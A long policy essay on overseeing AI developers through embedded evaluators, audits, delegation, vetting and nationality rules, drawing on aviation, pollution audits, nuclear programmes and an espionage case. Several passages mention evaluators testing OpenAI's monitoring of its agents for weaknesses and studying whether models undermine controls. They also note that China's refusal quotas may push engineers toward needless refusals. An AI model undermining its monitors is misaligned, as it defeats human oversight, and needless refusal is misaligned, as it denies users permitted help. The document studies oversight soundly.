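The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to make some official findings on its behalf. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

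The manufacturer first writes certification plans that explain how it will show that each system meets the rules. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to leave to the delegates. A delegate then checks the designs, analyses and test results, and signs to confirm that the system complies. The FAA issues the final certificate based largely on these signatures.

Until 2009 the FAA chose Boeing's delegates and dealt with them directly. A broader authorisation then let Boeing select and manage them itself. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 delegates, while the FAA office overseeing them had fewer than 50 people. According to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA had left 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016.

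The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. In 2016 Boeing made it considerably more powerful at low speeds, but key FAA certification engineers did not learn about the change. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

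Investigators for the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing's delegates had been under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the delegates who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Several delegates also knew about a worrying simulator test from 2012, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In that test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. The rules did not require Boeing to share the result, so delegates could keep silent without breaking them.

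Delegation was only part of the problem, since Boeing also misled specialists at the FAA itself. Federal prosecutors said that two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided how much training to require for pilots. Boeing admitted this in a 2021 agreement, although a jury acquitted the one technical pilot who stood trial. Even if the FAA had employed every certification engineer itself, it would still have depended on Boeing's staff to explain what the software did.

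Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each new delegate, assigns its own specialists to advise them, and can fine a manufacturer whose managers interfere with the delegates' work. Delegates may contact the FAA directly. Manufacturers must disclose systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's input, and the FAA has to examine the most important safety assumptions before it delegates the related findings.

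Boeing still pays the delegates. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. A government that borrowed this design for AI could bar managers from deciding the pay or layoff ranking of delegates who assess their products. It could also require delegates to report any test result that contradicts the company's safety case, even if no rule makes the company share it.

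### What changed auditors' behaviour in Gujarat

An outside auditor is still under pressure if the company can choose a more agreeable one next year. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories, about half of which stayed under the existing rules.

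For the other half, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so the factory could not choose the auditor or withhold payment. Independent engineers later repeated the measurements at some factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings.

Under the existing rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the dirtiest ones making most of the reduction.

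Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. Better professional norms cannot explain the difference, because these auditors had the same training and presumably the same conscience under both. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so they cannot say exactly how much each change contributed.

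Re-checks do not need to be very frequent. If engineers re-check one report in five at random and an auditor has falsified five, the chance that they re-check at least one of those five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Audits of AI developers are harder to re-check than audits of chimneys, because the second team would need the same access to the company's systems as the first, and the company might have changed the model in the meantime.

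### METR's access to Anthropic

AI developers have recently begun to combine the roles of resident inspector and outside auditor. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A year earlier, METR had reviewed one of the company's risk reports using written answers, interviews with key employees and internal documents that Anthropic shared. Evaluators with their own access can look for information that they would not have known to request.

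The arrangement also changes what Anthropic expects of its staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing a TechCrunch article, reports that the company encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. The company's permission matters a great deal because California's SB 53 does not cover reports to outside evaluators.

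METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can then say what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

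Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers let it access and use their models for free. It does not need their money, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it cannot do this work without access, and no law stops a company from ending a voluntary arrangement.

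This dependence can affect METR's work without any threat from the companies, and METR acknowledges that it has. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for good relationships influenced the design of an earlier exercise with several developers, including an option for companies to leave silently. That need also made METR slower to challenge redactions.

Still, METR has criticised the company that now gives it an office, which suggests that it does not aim only to please its host. In May 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey with a small sample.

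Six people can also read only a fraction of what a large developer produces. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell's company sells security services, but his point about numbers is hard to dispute. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change, while METR can publish its findings and officials must decide how to respond.

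### OpenAI's pilot and its four assessors

OpenAI first tried a more restricted arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how well the company monitored its own AI agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the devices it lent them stayed in the building.

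The two researchers found several new weaknesses in the monitoring, which shows that even a short visit can be useful. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers could not judge how much was missing.

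In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

The Apollo team may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for such work, that assessors can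 ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

| Arrangement | People and time | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them like colleagues | No prior approval; narrow redactions, which METR may discuss |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two people, three weeks | Some technical staff | A broad summary; evaluators could not disclose redactions |
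| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Staff approved in advance; others only after OpenAI is involved | Two reports; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. The terms on conversations with employees are more worrying. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so.

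OpenAI has some reason for this rule, because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong and a company should have a chance to correct it. But the rule affects the candour that an on-site inspector is meant to obtain, because an employee who knows that management may have to confirm her remark will expect managers to ask who made it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October has probably made such employees more cautious.

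Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often also approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article describes are largely public. OpenAI also has secrets to protect, and Reuters reports that developers fear evaluators could pass their secrets to competitors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

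None of the four assessments is mainly about whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, so a government would still depend on employees to reveal that the company had skipped a test.

### The White House Accord and audits required by law

OpenAI says these assessments support its promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump signed the Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The companies promised, among other things, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, so an official who thinks an assessment was too narrow cannot take the company to court over it.

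A promise this general allows very different kinds of assessment, and both Anthropic and OpenAI can say that they have invited outsiders in. METR's six people at Anthropic can publish criticism without permission. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly meant to help the company's own researchers improve their models, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits by law, so a developer cannot drop them when it dislikes the findings. A legal requirement still leaves open who selects the auditor and who checks the auditor's work. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire their own auditors every year, which is roughly the system that failed in Gujarat.

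An audit law can also fail because nobody checks whether companies obey it. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law left employers so much discretion that outsiders could not tell which were breaking it.

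A state could copy the Gujarat experiment by charging developers a fee, keeping a list of qualified evaluators and assigning them at random. But few organisations can do this work, and several of them already have relationships with the companies. If the list had only four names, a developer would soon know all of them well. A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute could re-check a sample of the evaluators' findings, and while the list is short, this would matter more than random assignment.

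### Licensing the people who sign

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes regulating AI engineers directly, as a profession established by statute. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would develop technical standards together and discipline members who broke them. Sharma argues that engineers now build what profit-seeking companies tell them to build, and that a licence would give them grounds to refuse bad instructions. If an engineer refused, a manager could not simply bring in an unlicensed replacement.

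Licensing would give AI staff much of what they now lack as a profession, including a sanction that the employer does not control. But data specialists, software engineers and researchers in many countries contribute to AI products, and it is hard to say which of them "build" a model. Established firms could also use entry requirements to keep out competitors. The failure of the software engineering examination suggests that few practitioners would seek a licence voluntarily, so the state would have to make it compulsory.

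It would be easier to license only the few people who sign a developer's safety assessment. British pension schemes have a similar arrangement. A company that runs a traditional pension scheme must have an actuary, who belongs to a professional body and calculates whether the scheme can pay what it has promised. The actuary must report any serious breach of the law to the Pensions Regulator, and this duty overrides most confidentiality obligations. An AI developer's signatory could have the same duty, and would know that an official might later compare the signed assessment with an evaluator's findings.

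### Capture by shared outlook

Inspectors can come to serve a company's interests without taking a bribe or hoping for a job. James Kwak, an American law professor, calls this cultural capture. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he writes that regulators may adopt the views of people they see as belonging to their own group, people whose status they admire, or people they know socially. These influences are strongest when the issue is complicated and the evidence does not settle it, because regulators then have to decide whose judgement to trust.

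This makes Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners less reassuring. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its examiners had missed so much. His 2009 report described a culture in which staff avoided disagreement and deferred to the banks. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

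Familiarity seems to affect auditors as well. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supplied global brands, and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before. Some factories may have improved between visits, but the researchers also found fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, and more when the auditors were better trained.

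AI evaluators are especially vulnerable to the kind of capture Kwak describes, because they belong to much the same community as the staff they assess. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Evaluators and developers' researchers read each other's papers and often agree on which risks matter most. An evaluator who worries mainly about models escaping control may pay less attention to, for example, how a company handles users in distress, and the company's safety staff may not notice the omission.

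The same closeness helps evaluators learn, because a researcher is more likely to confide in someone who understands her work and whom she has met before. Moving evaluators every few weeks would protect them from capture but destroy much of that trust. A better compromise might be to keep a core team for two or three years and have people from other fields, such as accident investigators, review its conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which deal with capture by reward. Such rules are needed, given that The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

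### When companies guess what the evaluator wants

A company may also adapt to its evaluator, which is the purpose of inspection when the evaluator cares about safety but a danger when the evaluator is a government with political preferences. China's 2024 technical standard for generative AI services requires a developer to assemble at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, including politically sensitive ones, and to ensure that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of them. Developers write the questions themselves, so their staff have to predict what officials would find unacceptable. The standard also limits how often a model may refuse harmless questions, but an engineer who is unsure will probably still prefer an unnecessary refusal to an answer that gets the company into trouble.

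Democratic governments can create a milder version of this pressure. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Two months later CAISI, the government's evaluator, reported how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. There are good reasons to measure foreign propaganda, but once a government evaluator grades answers about politics, an American developer may wonder how its own model's answers about the president will be graded.

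Staff can tilt a model toward the government without being ordered to. If an official told a company to make its model more favorable to the government, an engineer could refuse, a lawyer could object and a judge could rule on it. But if an engineer quietly adjusts the model before a test because her manager thinks the evaluators will like it better, a court has nothing to review. Staff who are very attentive to government are more likely to do this, so useful responsiveness has to mean carrying out actual directions rather than guessing what officials want.

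A government can reduce the guessing by keeping political opinions out of safety tests and publishing what counts as a failure before testing begins. It also helps if evaluators do not fear for their jobs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors work under commissioners who have long served fixed terms, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended. Hanson said the president had given no cause. A company that sees this may reasonably conclude that an inspector's technical judgement matters less than the president's opinion.

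## Vetting, nationality rules and loyalty to the state

An inspector can watch only the people a company has already hired. For some dangerous technologies, governments also influence who gets hired, by checking people's backgrounds and excluding most foreigners. They may then try to make the people hired feel they are working for their country. The United States treated its nuclear weapons scientists this way. Since the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026, some Americans have wanted AI developers' staff to face similar checks.

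### How a security clearance works

To apply for an American security clearance, a person must be sponsored for a particular job by a federal agency or a company that the government has approved for classified work. Normally only citizens can hold a clearance, though a foreigner with a rare skill occasionally gets limited access. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about ten years of addresses and jobs, and about foreign relatives, debts, drug use and arrests. Deliberately lying on the form is a crime.

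Investigators check records and, for a top-secret clearance, interview people who know the applicant. Officials compare the results with 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, debt and drinking. They refuse the clearance if they are still in doubt.

An engineer with a clearance may see a classified document only if she needs it for her work and has signed a secrecy agreement. For as long as she holds the clearance, automated systems check for new arrests and large debts, and she must report foreign travel and close foreign contacts.

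An agency with concerns about a clearance holder can suspend their access immediately. Contractors' employees usually get written reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The ordinary courts rarely examine the merits of these decisions, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance.

Revoking a clearance therefore lets a government punish an individual engineer without her employer's agreement, which it can seldom do to AI staff today. The threat might deter her from ignoring an order, but it might equally deter her from giving unwelcome advice.

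### Extra checks on nuclear weapons staff

People who handle American nuclear weapons or the material inside them need more than a security clearance. Under the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program, a supervisor, medical staff and security officials review each person every year. Members take random drug and alcohol tests, and must report worrying behaviour by colleagues as well as their own problems. A supervisor who has doubts about someone must take that person off sensitive work at once and investigate afterwards. For the most dangerous tasks, a separate rule requires two qualified people to be present.

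These checks do remove people. The armed forces run a similar programme, and between 1975 and 1990 they disqualified roughly 2.5 to 5 per cent of the people in it each year, often for drug use, drinking or negligence. These figures cannot show how many accidents the disqualifications prevented.

The checks have been less successful at ensuring honesty. In 2014 the US Air Force found that about half of the nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on tests of launch procedures or had known about the cheating. All of them had passed the reliability checks, but many believed that their careers depended on perfect scores, so workplace incentives mattered more than the vetting. Officials could easily check the few people at an AI developer who can copy a model's weights, but should not expect the checks to make those people report a failed safety test.

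### How well vetting finds disloyal people

Spies are rare, so most people who fail even a good screening test are innocent. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a lie detector test more accurate than the evidence justified. If officials set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,606 people would fail, including 1,598 innocent people. If they set it to fail only about 40 people, eight spies would pass.

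Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer born in the United States, passed two lie detector tests while selling secrets to Moscow. Katherine Herbig, who compiled American espionage cases for a Defense Department research centre, found in 2008 that about a third of the Americans who had begun spying since 1990 were naturalised citizens, a larger share than before. Asking about foreign ties is therefore reasonable, but most of these spies had been citizens from birth.

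Restricting access to a model's weights may reduce the risk of theft more than vetting does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one employee in a thousand would steal a model for a foreign government, and that 1,000 employees have access to its weights. The chance that at least one of them would steal it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Vetting that kept out half of such people would reduce the chance to about 39 per cent. Restricting access to 50 unvetted employees would reduce it to about 5 per cent. But restricting access would also leave fewer employees able to notice if the company secretly kept a copy of a model that a regulator had ordered it to delete.

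### Oppenheimer and the punishment of advice

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that built the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman rejected this advice. Oppenheimer did not disobey any orders, but supporters of the new bomb resented his influence. They included Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953.

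In November 1953 a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended his clearance and held a closed hearing the following spring. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports of them to Strauss. The hearing board concluded that Oppenheimer was loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, but advised by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. One of its reasons was that he had not supported the hydrogen bomb enthusiastically enough. In June 1954, the day before his clearance would have expired, the commission agreed by four votes to one, though it dropped that reason and relied on his character and his friendships with communists.

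The commission had a real complaint. In 1943 Oppenheimer waited months before telling security officers about a possible route for passing secrets to the Soviet Union, and then lied to protect a friend. But the commission knew about this when it cleared him in 1947. Since then, mostly his advice and the people in charge had changed. In December 2022 the US Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

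An AI researcher who tells a defence ministry that a model is too unreliable to choose targets is doing what Oppenheimer did in 1949. If the officials who want the weapon can also take away her clearance, she has a strong reason to be vague. A government that wants honest advice should have someone outside the programme decide on clearances, and should forbid revoking them over advice given in good faith.

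### How Livermore's scientists came to see weapons as a duty

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear campaigner, spent part of the late 1980s among the staff of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons. His book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) examines how they came to be at ease with the work. He had expected mostly conservatives but also met liberals, some of whom had opposed the Vietnam War. Many of the staff had come for interesting physics and excellent equipment rather than out of patriotism.

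Gusterson thinks the laboratory gradually changed how its weapons scientists saw themselves. Recruits waited months for a clearance while investigators interviewed their friends. They then learned secrets that they could not discuss at home, which drew them closer to colleagues. Designers proved themselves by taking a device through years of reviews to an underground nuclear test. Most came to believe that nuclear weapons exist to prevent war, and that designing them well is therefore a moral duty.

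Gusterson could not observe how the same people would have turned out elsewhere, and those who found the work repugnant presumably never applied or soon left. Still, the staff's varied politics suggest that the laboratory did more than hire people who already agreed with it. AI developers share some of the laboratory's features, including secrecy and a conviction that dangerous technology is safer in their hands. But Livermore did its work for the government, whereas an AI developer's staff can feel an equally strong duty to a company.

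A sense of duty did not always make Livermore's staff candid with Washington. In the 1980s Edward Teller, the laboratory's co-founder, gave senior officials greatly exaggerated accounts of a proposed X-ray laser for shooting down missiles. Roy Woodruff, who ran the weapons programme, drafted letters correcting these accounts, but the laboratory's director would not let him send them. Woodruff resigned from his post in 1985. All three men had clearances and believed in the laboratory's mission, yet officials continued to receive the more optimistic accounts.

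### Deemed exports and what a nationality bar does to a team

Los Alamos and Livermore were government laboratories, whereas AI developers mostly do unclassified work, so their staff need no clearance, and many are foreign nationals. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, a US think tank, found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

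American export law can restrict foreign staff even when they work inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in California, even in conversation or briefly on a screen, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Before sharing technology with a foreign employee, the company must check whether it is on the control list and, if so, whether exporting it to that country requires a licence. If it does, the employee must not have access to the technology until the licence arrives. A company that sponsors a skilled worker for one of several common visas must certify that it has done this check.

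The rule exempts published research, permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people with asylum. Its reach also depends on what the government has decided to control. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration abandoned that change in May. The Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of the company's two newest models for two weeks.

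A nationality bar hampers a research team more than the number of people barred would suggest, because researchers work by talking to each other. A team of eight contains 28 pairs of colleagues. If four members may not see the model's weights, only 6 of those pairs can discuss the weights freely. If the barred staff include the person who wrote the monitoring software, her colleagues have to describe a fault to her without showing it.

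A government that issues a withdrawal order at such a company may also find that the people who understand the system best are not allowed to work on it. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the world's first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942. Although the United States was at war with Italy, its government vetted him and let him continue his work.

### The recorder at OpenAI

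In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi software engineer at the company, of hiding it. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device*, the Justice Department says cameras filmed him near the room, which it says he had no permission to enter. It also says someone had used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about recording devices. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

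Prosecutors told the court that Alfozan was a danger to national security, though they have charged nobody with spying. Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reports the government's claim that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project. The Saudi consulate also offered to pay his whole bond. His lawyers replied that he would put up all his own wealth, about $1 million, to guarantee that he would appear for trial. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that he allegedly uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, a file storage service, and that he denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia.

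By November the case for espionage looked weaker. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered his release on 24 November, saying there was "no spy story" before the court. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, on one of Alfozan's devices and trade-secret material on his computer.

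The government moved the next day to have him detained again, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His trial is due to start in January 2027. After the arrest, OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data (Quinn, *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*).

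A bar on foreign nationals modelled on the deemed-export rules would not have applied to Alfozan, because he had been a permanent resident since 2020. His lawyers say he was about to become a citizen, so even a citizens-only rule might not have excluded him for long. If the prosecutors are right about his Saudi contacts, a duty to report foreign job offers, like the one clearance holders have, would have been more relevant than a nationality rule. He was open about some of his ties, saying in an Arabic podcast the month before his arrest that he and other Saudis in Silicon Valley advised Saudi organisations on technology.

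### Calls for screening and their costs

The arrest revived an old argument about foreign staff. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) reproduces a Washington Post report that Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire urged technology companies to focus on hiring US citizens. Mint reports that Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, told Fox News that a spy could learn plenty without stealing a whole model, by finding out what a company is working on and with whom. An earlier opinion piece, Splice Today's *America's AI boom comes with a national security question*, proposes stricter background checks, narrower access to weights, and FBI liaison officers inside the major developers.

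Companies had already taken some steps in this direction. In 2024, Google and OpenAI tightened their screening of staff and recruits, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, which cites the Financial Times. Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that OpenAI later installed fingerprint controls, but neither measure kept the recorder out of the conference room.

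Concerns about foreign staff have some basis in real thefts. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. But the warning signs in his case concerned his conduct. According to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*, the indictment said that he uploaded hundreds of files to a personal account, hid two jobs with Chinese companies, and had a colleague scan his badge while he was in China. Comparing badge records with travel records might have caught him earlier, and that check works equally well for employees of any nationality, including Americans.

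A citizenship requirement would not have excluded Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen who took bribes while a manager at Twitter to pass on users' information for Saudi Arabia. The US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* describes how a jury convicted him.

Barring foreign nationals could cause a large loss of talent. Katrina Mulligan, who works on national security at OpenAI, said in April 2026 that only half of the world's 300 top AI researchers were American. She called foreign staff a "national strategic asset" and wanted a faster route to citizenship for them. OpenAI benefits from hiring them, but an example from rocketry supports her argument. In 1950 the US government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected him of communism. It held him under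 partial house arrest for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

A company that adopted a citizens-only rule on its own initiative would probably break the law. American employers generally may not refuse to hire permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens. Federal law also prohibits discrimination based on national origin, so a company that questioned only its Chinese-born engineers about their relatives would risk breaking the law even if those engineers were all citizens.

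Suspicion can also make people avoid the government. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. It also led to charges against university scientists, and several of those cases collapsed. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer the survey, but the number of Chinese-born scientists leaving the United States rose after the campaign began.

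An engineer who expects officials to see her as a suspect is unlikely to tell them about a safety problem. After Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI employees discussed on the internal messaging system whether the Trump administration might press the company to stop hiring foreigners. In court papers that March, the Pentagon's Emil Michael had already listed Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China among his concerns about the company. Foreign employees who read both stories have reason to avoid drawing attention to themselves.

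Checking the conduct and access of everyone who can reach the model weights would avoid most of this resentment. It would also address OpenAI employees' complaint that too many people could see too much.

### Technology executives in uniform

Governments can also try to make people in industry feel part of the state. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer. They were to advise the army on technology for about 120 hours a year. They took the officer's oath to the Constitution after much less training than most officers receive.

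Efraim Benmelech and Carola Frydman, in *Military CEOs* (2015), found that chief executives of large American companies who had served in the armed forces were considerably less likely to be involved in corporate fraud. But those executives had mostly served full-time when they were young, while a part-time commission of 120 hours a year amounts to fifteen working days in middle age. Nobody has shown that such a commission makes an executive more candid with regulators or quicker to carry out an order against the company.

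The army's authority over the four applies mainly while they are on duty, and none of them would normally be the one to withdraw a model. They might help engineers understand what the armed forces want and why, much as Janowitz hoped. But employees who dislike military work may trust an executive less once he holds a commission. The arrangement could also influence the army more than the companies, since the four advise an army that buys, or might buy, their employers' products. The army said it would guard against conflicts of interest.

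### Party organisations and travel limits in China

China ties technology companies to its rulers much more directly, through the kind of control Huntington called subjective. The Communist Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any company with at least three full members, and company law obliges firms to provide the conditions for its work. By the Party's count, 73 per cent of private companies had a Party organisation at the end of 2017. Members attend study sessions and are subject to Party discipline as well as their managers' authority. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, all have Party committees, often with a senior manager as secretary.

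These organisations seem to have some effect on how companies behave. In 2018 the Chinese economists Dong Zhiqiang and Wei Xiahai reported that private firms with Party organisations protected employees' rights better. The difference may have other causes, such as company size, since large companies are more likely both to have a Party organisation and to follow labour law.

ByteDance's history suggests that a Party committee may matter less than an order backed by force. The company already had a committee in April 2018, but the committee had not kept its popular joke-sharing app within the regulators' limits, and regulators permanently closed the app for vulgar content. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, responded the next day with a public apology, promising to strengthen the Party's work in the company and to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

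China has also reportedly restricted AI researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the restrictions affect.

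A researcher who cannot leave the country has fewer ways to escape an order she dislikes, so travel limits probably make open refusal rarer. But they don't encourage her to report faults to officials, and Party discipline can discourage it. At the start of January 2020, the discipline office of a hospital in Wuhan reprimanded Ai Fen, who ran its emergency department, after doctors circulated a laboratory report she had shared about a SARS-like virus. She later told a Chinese magazine that she wished she had ignored the reprimand and told everyone she could.

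## How researchers' own limits become public rules

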